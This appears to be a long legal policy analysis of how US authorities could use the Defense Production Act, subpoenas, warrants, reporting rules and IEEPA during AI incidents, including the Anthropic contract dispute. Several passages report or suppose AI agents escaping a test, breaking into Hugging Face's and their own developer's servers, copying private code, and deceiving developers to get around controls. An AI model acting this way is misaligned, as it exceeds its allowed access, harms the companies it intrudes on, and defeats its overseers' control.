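The president can use the Act's main powers only to promote "the national defense", but the phrase covers far more than the military. It includes energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, and later "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

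The Act's definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure protection and emergency preparedness, which brings most AI incidents within its reach. It defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. A hospital network or a power grid's control software can qualify even if there is no physical damage. Emergency preparedness means preparing for a "hazard" or dealing with its effects, and the Stafford Act's definition of a hazard includes accidents and man-caused events. An AI failure can therefore count as a matter of national defense even if it could never support a major disaster declaration. The president doesn't have to declare a disaster or a national emergency first.

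### How a rated order works

Title I of the Act lets the government compel companies to supply it, mainly through rated orders. A rated order is a government-backed order that a supplier must accept and fill ahead of other customers' orders. The government regularly uses rated orders for defense purchases, including software and IT services.

The president has delegated most of these powers through Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in 2012. Before anyone places a rated order, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must determine in writing that the program it supports is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. For most AI incidents, this would be the secretary of homeland security. The executive order divides the economy among several departments, with Agriculture covering food, for example, and Health and Human Services covering medical supplies.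 The Commerce Department covers the rest, including computing and AI models. These delegations can change quickly. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) describes a September order that lets either department use certain energy powers independently.

Under Commerce Department regulations, the buyer sends an order with a priority rating, a delivery date and a signature. The supplier normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject it, depending on the rating. An emergency preparedness order can shorten this to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or six hours if it has already occurred. After accepting, the supplier must put the order ahead of any unrated work that would delay it. It must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for what it needs to fill the order.

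Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier can refuse an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. It can also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This last ground could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer's most capable model may be one it hasn't released.

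Anyone who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. Under section 707, a company that obeys an order owes no damages for anything it did or failed to do as a result, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, a cloud company that delays a customer's work to fill a rated order does not have to compensate that customer.

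### Allocation, subsidies and voluntary agreements

Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions. The government used this power in the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian manufacturers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies. Otherwise it has barely been used since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest court, whom Rozenshtein cites.

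An allocation order under Commerce's regulations can take three forms. It can require a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, require it to take or stop some action, or cap how much of a material someone may use.

The government must make two further findings before it can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Under Executive Order 13603, the responsible secretary makes the findings and the president must approve them. The statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, so an ordinary rated order for computing time doesn't need them. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes them as a condition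 for any use of Title I.

Title III lets the government fund production instead of ordering it, through loans, advance purchases or subsidies for new capacity. In July 2025, MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its stock under this title. Spending over $50 million on one industrial shortfall normally requires an act of Congress, although presidents have regularly waived this requirement. Title III could help pay for secure data centers before a crisis, but it would be of little help in the first week of one.

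The Act also protects competitors from antitrust claims when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. Trump made that finding for munitions on June 11, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). A similar agreement could let AI developers that chose to join coordinate their response to an attack, for instance by jointly restricting a capability that criminals were using.

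### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

Hegseth made his threat at a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those restrictions, but in January Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

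No order under the Act became public. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that the military needed Claude badly enough to compel its sale. The threat still matters because it raised the question of what Title I can make an AI company do. As Rozenshtein argued the day after the meeting, that depends on what the government wants to order.

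The government would have had a strong case if it had wanted only faster access to the product that other customers receive. It could have placed a rated order, which would have put it ahead of those customers. But access to that product was never in dispute, because Anthropic was already willing to sell to the Pentagon on its usual terms.

The more likely demand was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that the product would have the same weights and capabilities, and that only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. The regulations help Anthropic here, because they let a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. But Commerce can override that rule, and the allocation power lets the president distribute services "upon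 such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side was certain to win. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Commerce's regulations reserve allocation for cases where rated orders can't meet defense needs, or could do so only by severely disrupting the economy. The Pentagon could get enough Claude but objected to the contract terms. Commerce could rewrite its regulations, but a court might question why the government needed a power over scarce goods to settle a disagreement about terms.

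An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would have been the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Federal agencies have taken the view that the Act can force companies to accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. Baker argues that Congress would have stated such a power clearly, and it didn't. The major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims vast powers, supports this argument. But the government could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item.

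Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act. But it would face a First Amendment argument that training a model involves editorial choices. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the Constitution protects those choices.

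A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which can happen within days. Much of the pressure comes before any order is issued, because a credible threat may be enough to get the government what it wants if executives aren't sure they would win in court.

### Buying computing capacity and defensive AI in a crisis

Most of these difficulties disappear if the government wants something that companies already sell. Suppose criminals have used a downloaded model to disable several hospitals. The secretary of homeland security determines that restoring the hospitals' systems is a national defense program. An authorized agency then sends rated orders to a cloud company for servers and to an AI developer for a model that can analyze the malicious code. Because the hazard has already occurred, the orders can require an answer within six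 hours. If the companies have no spare capacity, they can delay other customers' orders without paying damages. The agency still needs money to pay the companies, and the cyber response fund might supply some of it.

An order to supply the government is less drastic than commandeering a data center, because the company keeps its property, runs its own machines and is paid. The Act once had a separate title for requisitioning property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. That title was part of the procedure that Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome in the steel case.

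Even a willing supplier might not have the right product. A rated order for an ordinary commercial model would get the government the same safety filters that hampered Hugging Face's investigators in July. Officials can order a less restricted version if the developer already sells one to vetted security teams. Otherwise, they again face the argument over whether changing a model's restrictions makes it a different product.

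An unreleased model is harder for the government to get, because the developer could invoke the exception for things it makes only for its own use. The same exception could cover a data center that a developer built for its own training and has never rented out. Commerce could direct the company to accept the order anyway, but it would then rely on the less tested parts of Title I.

If a hosted model has shown attackers how to get into power companies' networks, and an attack looks imminent, officials could place rated orders for security testing and repairs at those companies. The developer might be the best supplier, since it knows what its model has revealed. The orders would help protect the power companies but wouldn't shut down the model. Rated orders would do even less about AI agents that had escaped from a test, unless the victims needed equipment or specialists they couldn't otherwise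 get in time.

The Act is well suited to a grid failure. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration and then the new Bush administration used it to keep natural gas flowing to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility whose suppliers feared it could not pay. If many AI systems together brought down a grid, officials could similarly give priority to orders for replacement equipment and engineers. The Act would be of little use in a market crash with the same cause, because putting some orders ahead of others doesn't restore confidence in share prices.

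### Could an allocation order stop a model?

Some crises call for restricting supply, and the allocation power is the only part of Title I that might allow this. A government lawyer could argue that the power to divide up a service includes the power to decide that some people get none. Commerce's regulations list stopping production of an item and prohibiting the use of particular facilities as examples of what an allocation directive can require. If a hosted model is helping people attack power companies, restricting it protects critical infrastructure, which is part of national defense. On this argument, the president could allocate none of the model's service to the public.

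The government can use an allocation power to shut down a lawful business, and there is a wartime precedent of sorts. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, acting under an earlier allocation law with wording very similar to the Act's. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation.

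But the Board closed the gold mines because it wanted their equipment and hoped their miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. Korean War limits on civilian copper likewise left more copper for weapons. In each case the government moved something scarce to a more important user. A dangerous model is a problem because too many people can get it, and switching it off does not supply the defense effort with anything it lacks.

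The findings required to control the civilian market are a poor fit for banning a model. Officials would have to find that the model was scarce and essential to the national defense while arguing that nobody should use it. They might try to avoid the findings by arguing that the statute mentions only "material", whereas a hosted model is arguably a service, or that an order to one company does not control the "general distribution" of anything. Neither argument is frivolous, but Executive Order 13603 extends the findings to services connected with a material, and a court would probably want much clearer wording before accepting that a law about industrial supply contains a power to ban software.

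The government's best chance of taking a model offline under the act would be an order for computing capacity. If the military or a damaged utility needed the data center running the model, an allocation order could give it that capacity, and the model might go offline as a side effect. A court might well uphold the order if the need was real. But the developer could move the model to other machines, and an order based on an invented need could be challenged as a pretext. Such orders wouldn't work against an open-weight model, because there would be copies the government couldn't find.

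The reply is therefore stronger than the argument when a developer contests the order, and the Act probably can't force an unwilling company to shut down a model. It could, however, make a shutdown easier for a willing one. A developer might fear lawsuits from thousands of business customers if it withdrew a model overnight. If it asked for an order and obeyed it, section 707 would give it a defense even if a court later held the order invalid.

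### Whether the Act is in force

Congress has reauthorized provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes late. Most of the powers lapsed from October to November 2025, during a government shutdown. They had last lapsed in 1990 and 1991. The funding law that ended the shutdown revived them until January 30, 2026, and Congress then extended them to September 30.

The next extension came in another stopgap funding law. The Senate passed it by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on September 2. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) moves the expiration date from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026 and does not change the powers. The administration has continued to use them. On October 8, Trump announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries, according to the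 Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, with six days left. Congress had not passed another stopgap funding bill by November 30, when *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on the negotiations. Senator Mike Rounds expected one that would last until February or March. Extending agencies' funding would not be enough, because Congress also has to change the Act's own expiry date. If Congress doesn't extend that date, officials won't be able to place new rated orders or issue allocation orders after it passes, but the provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from liability are permanent.

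A longer extension could come with tighter conditions. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the expiring powers until September 30, 2031, but would let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August it had no companion bill in the Senate.

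Most AI incidents, including the attack on the hospitals, are not natural disasters, so they would have to qualify as national emergencies under the bill. That requirement would be a modest obstacle in a real crisis, since the president can declare a national emergency on his own. It would be more awkward in a dispute like the one with Anthropic, where the president would have to explain publicly what emergency a company's contract terms had caused.

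The bill would also bar the government from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year. The president could extend this by up to 180 days after personally reporting to Congress that national defense required it, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracking site. The same limit appears in an amendment to the annual defense bill that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June. The limit would matter most if a court accepted that allocation can keep a model off the market, because the government would then have at most 18 months to find another legal basis.

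## Compelling logs, weights and technical information from developers

No US agency has a power written specifically to compel information from AI developers, whereas the European Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose models. American officials would have to combine several older powers to find out what happened in an AI incident. A search warrant is probably the fastest of these, and section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the broadest.

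Responders may want facts about the incident, such as which model caused it and whether it is still running. They may also want logs, which record what users typed and what agents did at each step. Safety-test results would show whether the developer knew that the model could behave as it did. The weights would let the government run and study the model.

| What responders want | Power most likely to reach it | How fast | Penalty for refusing |
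|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the incident | Section 705 demand or grand jury subpoena | Same day if the company cooperates, days or weeks if it objects | Section 705: fine up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Grand jury: contempt of court |
| Logs of the developer's own agents | Search warrant | Hours | Agents can seize the records |
| Users' conversations | Warrant under the Stored Communications Act | Hours to obtain, often longer for the company to answer | Contempt of court |
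| Safety-test results | Section 705 demand, or a Federal Trade Commission order | Days to months | As above for section 705; daily fines for some Commission orders |
| Weights | Warrant if they are evidence of a crime; section 705 is arguable | Probably slow, because the developer would sue | As above |

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports, inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

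Before using the power, officials must define the inquiry's scope and purpose. They must also establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A prepared agency could do both in an afternoon. But if federal experts had already examined the model under the voluntary scheme that Trump set up in June 2026, Commerce might have to explain why their results were not enough.

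If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Contempt is a more serious threat to a large developer than the $10,000 fine. Section 705 gives the president this subpoena power until two years after the Act expires, but the Act's expiry clause also covers section 705, so if the Act lapsed, a developer could dispute whether the power was still in force.

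### Biden's 2023 order and the reporting rule

President Biden used this power for AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It required developers to disclose their training, security measures and safety-test results, and companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). Developers also had to report who held the weights and how the weights were protected. The order didn't name section 705, but Bullock and colleagues inferred from its wording and officials' statements that this section was the main legal basis.

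The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) requiring developers to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The reports would include results from tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters would also have to report. Companies would have to answer follow-up questions from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*).

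The Commerce Department argued that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with them.

Critics thought this stretched a law about industrial supply. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the order an overreach that violated developers' privacy and property rights. It argued that AI had little connection to national defense, noting that no model had yet won a $5 million prize for matching a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and OpenAI's models have since broken into another company's servers, which weakens this part of the argument.

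Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, made a stronger case. Section 705 covers only information needed to administer the Act. The Act exists to make sure critical goods are available, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation, and that a court might apply the major questions doctrine. She also cited *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision on a different statute, for the principle that a president must show a clear "nexus" between an order and the purposes of the law behind it.

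Bullock and colleagues argued that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as machining is. In 2018 the Bureau used section 705 to study the supply chain for the C-17 military aircraft, and its assessment devoted more than ten pages to physical security and cybersecurity spending. But they accepted that the AI order was unusual because its survey would continue indefinitely, while earlier ones had recorded the state of an industry at one moment. President George H.W. Bush had objected in 1992 even to collecting such data in peacetime.

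The courts never settled the dispute. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. Section 705 did not change, so a president could make a new demand without new legislation.

Mehra's test would help the government in many emergencies. She accepted that the president could require disclosures aimed at a specific threat and tied to a concrete defense need. A demand for records about a model that had just helped attackers enter a power company's network would fit that description much better than a demand for quarterly reports from a whole industry. An accident at an American company that involved no foreign adversary and harmed only software companies would be a harder case.

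### Warrants, grand juries and users' data

To get a search warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they have probable cause to believe a particular place contains evidence of a crime. They can apply by phone, so they may have a warrant within hours. The company holding the evidence doesn't have to be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper that wasn't suspected of a crime.

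An AI accident may not be a crime. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without authorization, so if nobody told the AI agents to break in, perhaps nobody committed that offense. But investigators usually won't know this on the first day, and a break-in by an unknown intruder looks like a crime. A judge would probably grant a warrant then, but might hesitate a week later if everyone agreed it was an accident.

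Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to demand documents or testimony without a judge's approval or probable cause, but a company normally has days or weeks to respond and can ask a court to cancel the subpoena. A court can jail a witness for up to 18 months for refusing to obey. Employees can invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, but a company can't.

In an emergency, grand jury secrecy might prevent CISA from using what a grand jury learned to warn other companies. Prosecutors can share grand jury material with officials who are helping them enforce criminal law, and there are exceptions for foreign attacks, sabotage and terrorism, but a software accident doesn't clearly fit any of these.

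Users' conversations have extra protection under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what providers of communication and remote computing services can disclose. How the Act applies to chatbot conversations isn't settled, but a careful prosecutor would get a warrant for their contents. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as a customer's name, payment method and connection times. Officials can also require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the request once. No judge has to approve the request, which stops the provider from deleting the records but doesn't let officials read them.

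The Act's emergency exception allows a provider to give the government users' data if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Officials can describe the danger and ask for the data, but the provider decides whether to disclose it. The exception would easily cover an attack on hospitals, but not the theft of source code, however large the financial loss.

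### CISA's subpoena and the federal reporting rule

CISA can issue administrative subpoenas, but only to identify the owners of vulnerable systems so that it can warn them. It must first have found a security flaw in an internet-connected system that appears to belong to critical infrastructure, and been unable to work out who owns the system. It can then subpoena the owner's identity and contact details, usually from an internet provider. CISA can't use this power to get an AI developer's logs or test results.

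Once its final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organizations to report a qualifying incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the rule. The rule reached the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

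The draft of the final rule is not public, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so nobody outside the government knows how broad it will be. Even under a broad rule, a developer would not have to report an incident merely because its model had attacked someone else, since the duty to report falls on the organization that *experiences* the incident. OpenAI's models also broke into OpenAI's own systems in July, which the company might have had to report if it had been a covered organization.

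If CISA suspects that a covered organization has failed to report, it will be able to request information and, after 72 hours without an adequate answer, issue a subpoena. With the original 72-hour reporting window, that makes six days before CISA can compel disclosure.

### Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions for an industry study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet about their investments and partnerships, and gave them 45 days to respond. Daily fines begin only if a company still hasn't answered 30 days after a formal notice of default.

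The Commission can also issue a civil investigative demand when it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, such as a developer misleading customers about the safety of its testing. It would have to go to court to enforce the demand. Bullock and colleagues thought the Commission's powers might help the government track AI development, which seems right. The powers are better for finding out later what a company knew than for stopping an incident in progress.

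### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

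The definition covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the July break-in did not. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Escaped agents might meet that description, but the developer would be the first to judge whether they did.

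New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report, and a first violation will carry a fine of up to $1 million.

Neither California's law nor New York's is a good way to demand more information. A California report has to give only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York may come to require more detailed reports, because the new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules. Either state's attorney general could subpoena records while investigating a suspected violation, but such an investigation would normally take weeks or months.

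### The first day after agents escape

Suppose a software company calls the FBI to report that an AI agent is copying its private code. The company can hand over its own logs immediately. But it might be that nobody knows whose agent it is, and officials can't send a demand to a developer they haven't identified. In July, OpenAI realized that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face nine days after it began.

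By late morning, the FBI can request that the online services used by the agent preserve their records, and prosecutors can subpoena the account details. If these lead to the developer by noon, the FBI would call to ask which model is involved, whether it is still running, and what else it has reached. The developer has good reasons to answer, since it needs to stop the agents too, but its answers are voluntary at this point. The developer would be unwise to delete anything, because destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime.

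During the afternoon, prosecutors can apply for a warrant covering the agents' logs, security alerts and staff messages. No outside customer was using these agents, so the Stored Communications Act should be much less of an obstacle than it would be for chatbot conversations. With a cooperative judge, investigators could have the files that evening, but they might not understand them, because a warrant doesn't oblige the developer's engineers to explain anything.

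Commerce could send a section 705 demand the same evening if it had drafted one in advance. The demand could require a written account of the incident and the results of earlier safety tests, and could call engineers to testify under oath. But if the developer refused, the government would spend the following days in court. California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour one would not have passed by midnight, and the federal reporting rule is not yet in force.

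So on the first day the government can compel a developer to hand over existing records if it convinces a judge that they may be evidence of a crime. Live access to the developer's systems, new tests of the model and help from its engineers would in practice depend on the developer's consent. Companies are more willing to share details of an attack because a 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits for doing so. Congress extended that law's information-sharing provisions only until December 11, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

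Officials need different things in the other test incidents. If attackers have been using a hosted model to learn how to break into power companies' networks, the best evidence is in users' conversations, so officials need a warrant or the provider's help. If criminals run a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no logs of the attack, and officials can download the weights themselves. When many companies' systems fail together, each developer knows only a small part of what happened. Section 705 may be most useful in that case, because Commerce has long used it to question a whole industry at once.

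### Demanding the weights

Biden's order required developers to report who held the weights, but not to hand the weights over. A government lawyer could argue that section 705 of the Defense Production Act already allows the government to demand them, because weights are "information" and the computers storing them are "property" that officials can inspect. The argument is reasonable if investigators want to examine the model, but much weaker if the government wants to keep a copy and use it, because it would then have the developer's product. Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953, and a court could treat that as a reason not to read the same power into a section about records.

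A warrant might work better if the model itself carried out a break-in, since investigators can seize property used to commit a crime, but this again requires that a crime took place.

Developers would object that weights are trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. But showing a secret to officials doesn't make it public, and federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison. Section 705 also protects confidential information, though the president can release it if he decides that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense.

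The strength of the property objection depends on how the government uses the model. Studying it for a week is close to an ordinary inspection, but running it for the government's own purposes looks more like a taking that requires payment. The 1958 ruling against gold mine owners is a poor precedent for the government here, because it had closed their mines without taking possession of them.

The security objection is harder to answer, because every copy of the weights gives thieves another target and federal networks are not obviously safer than a leading developer's. The sensible response is for investigators to examine the weights where they are already stored. Section 705 allows inspection on the premises. It also lets a company keep its records in their usual place if it supplies a certified copy or signs an agreed statement of what they contain. Copying the weights would create the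 risk the developer was trying to avoid, so an agreed statement and supervised tests in its own data center would make more sense.

Officials would rarely need the weights on the first day, since they can learn what an agent did much more quickly from logs. The case for access to the weights becomes stronger later, if the government stops trusting the developer's account and wants to check for itself whether the model would do the same thing again.

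## Blocking foreign AI models and services

Although a Chinese developer can ignore an American subpoena, the president can cut it off from American customers, banks and cloud companies. He would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that presidents use mainly for sanctions. Within days, an IEEPA order could stop a foreign company from selling an AI service in the United States. IEEPA is much less useful against a model whose weights are already public, partly because Congress wrote an exception for information and partly because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

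### What IEEPA allows

Before using IEEPA, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and declare a national emergency over it. The source of the threat must be wholly or substantially outside the United States. The president can use IEEPA only to deal with that threat, and a different threat needs a new declaration.

Once the emergency is in force, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president take any of nine actions, including to "regulate", "compel", "nullify" and "prohibit", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). These powers cover buying, using, transferring, importing or otherwise dealing in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". An order can take effect as soon as the president signs it. A willful violation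 can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, far more than under the Defense Production Act.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires both a foreign link to the threat and a foreign interest in the property. When an American developer's AI agents escape from a test, there is usually neither. If foreign hackers are getting help from a model hosted in the United States, the president could forbid the developer from serving them, but everyone else could still use the model.

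A Chinese company clearly has an interest in its own app, its servers and its customers' payments. Its interest in model weights it has given away is less certain. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use IEEPA to sanction certain self-running programs on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency. The court reasoned that the programs were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. Open-weight models differ in an important way, because their developers usually keep some legal rights through a license. But an American company could still cite the case to argue that the developer no longer has any interest in the copy on the company's own computer.

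### The exception for informational materials

In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "informational materials" such as books and films. In 1994 Congress extended this exception to any format or medium and added CD-ROMs to the list of examples. A separate exception protects personal communications that don't transfer anything of value.

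The exception became important for software in 2020. That August, President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department then prohibited American app stores from distributing them and American companies from hosting them. Federal judges blocked the measures against both apps, but relied on the exception only in the TikTok cases.

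In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on TikTok in September, hours before it was due to start, and the remaining restrictions in December. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not what people posted. Nichols answered that Congress had ruled out indirect restrictions too, and found that the measures probably violated both exceptions. In Pennsylvania, Judge Wendy Beetlestone relied on the informational-materials exception in a case brought by three TikTok creators. In California, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler instead relied on the First Amendment when she blocked the WeChat ban. She found that it raised serious constitutional questions because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app.

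These rulings were all preliminary, and President Biden revoked the orders in 2021 before an appeals court settled the matter. Congress can also pass a separate law that the exception does not limit, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

No court has decided whether an AI model is informational material. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it plausible that Anthropic's models qualify, and notes that a company argued this in a lawsuit in June 2026. The case seems stronger for published weights, which people download as a finished file. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit the exception for informational material to material that already exists, and a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. If courts accept that distinction, the exception will protect open-weight models more than hosted ones, even though the government can't switch off open-weight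 models later.

The main objection is that people use weights as a tool and don't read them, so a court could decide that a model is more like a machine than a book. But Congress listed CD-ROMs without specifying what had to be on them, and many CD-ROMs contained software.

### What the tariff ruling changed

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then used the law's power to "regulate" imports to charge duties that at one point reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, that Congress has always been explicit and set limits when delegating its tariff power, and that none of the nine verbs in IEEPA's grant of authority covers raising revenue.

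The ruling doesn't affect ordinary sanctions. Roberts gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA's verbs allow, and cited a 2001 order that kept out diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. An order keeping a Chinese chatbot out of American app stores is much closer to the diamond order than to a tariff. But IEEPA probably doesn't allow some measures milder than a ban, such as a fee for each use of a Chinese model, because the Court rejected the government's argument that a power to prohibit imports must include the "less extreme" power to tax them.

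Parts of the opinion would still help a company fighting a ban. The Court expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. It also described the verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." An American clinic that runs a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen on its own computer and pays nobody abroad could argue that it isn't engaged in foreign commerce.

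The company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, though that argument's chances are harder to predict. Roberts applied the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency laws, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three others thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to reject the tariffs, and the remaining three dissented. One reason against the tariffs was that no president had imposed any under IEEPA in the law's half century. A company could make a similar point about a ban on private use of free software.

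### Commerce Department reviews of foreign technology

The president can act against Chinese technology without declaring a new emergency. In May 2019, Trump declared one over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. Executive Order 13873 lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in technology from those adversaries or attach conditions to them. The Harvard essay argues that the order is a poor basis for restricting Anthropic's models because it was meant for imports, which makes it a better fit for Chinese models.

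Commerce's rules for using this power are in Part 791 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their list of foreign adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A transaction can be buying, importing, installing or using a product, as well as continuing activities such as updating software or hosting an app for download. The rules cover a transaction if it involves technology from a company that an adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and if it falls into one of several listed categories, which include AI. They could therefore cover an American company's use of Qwen, or of Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot.

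The secretary of commerce can start a review with or without a referral from another agency. Commerce looks for an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety. If it finds one, it consults other agencies and issues an initial determination. The companies then have 30 days to object or propose changes. After consulting the agencies again, Commerce makes a final determination to prohibit the transaction, permit it, or permit it with conditions. The final determination is normally due within 180 days, but the secretary can take longer.

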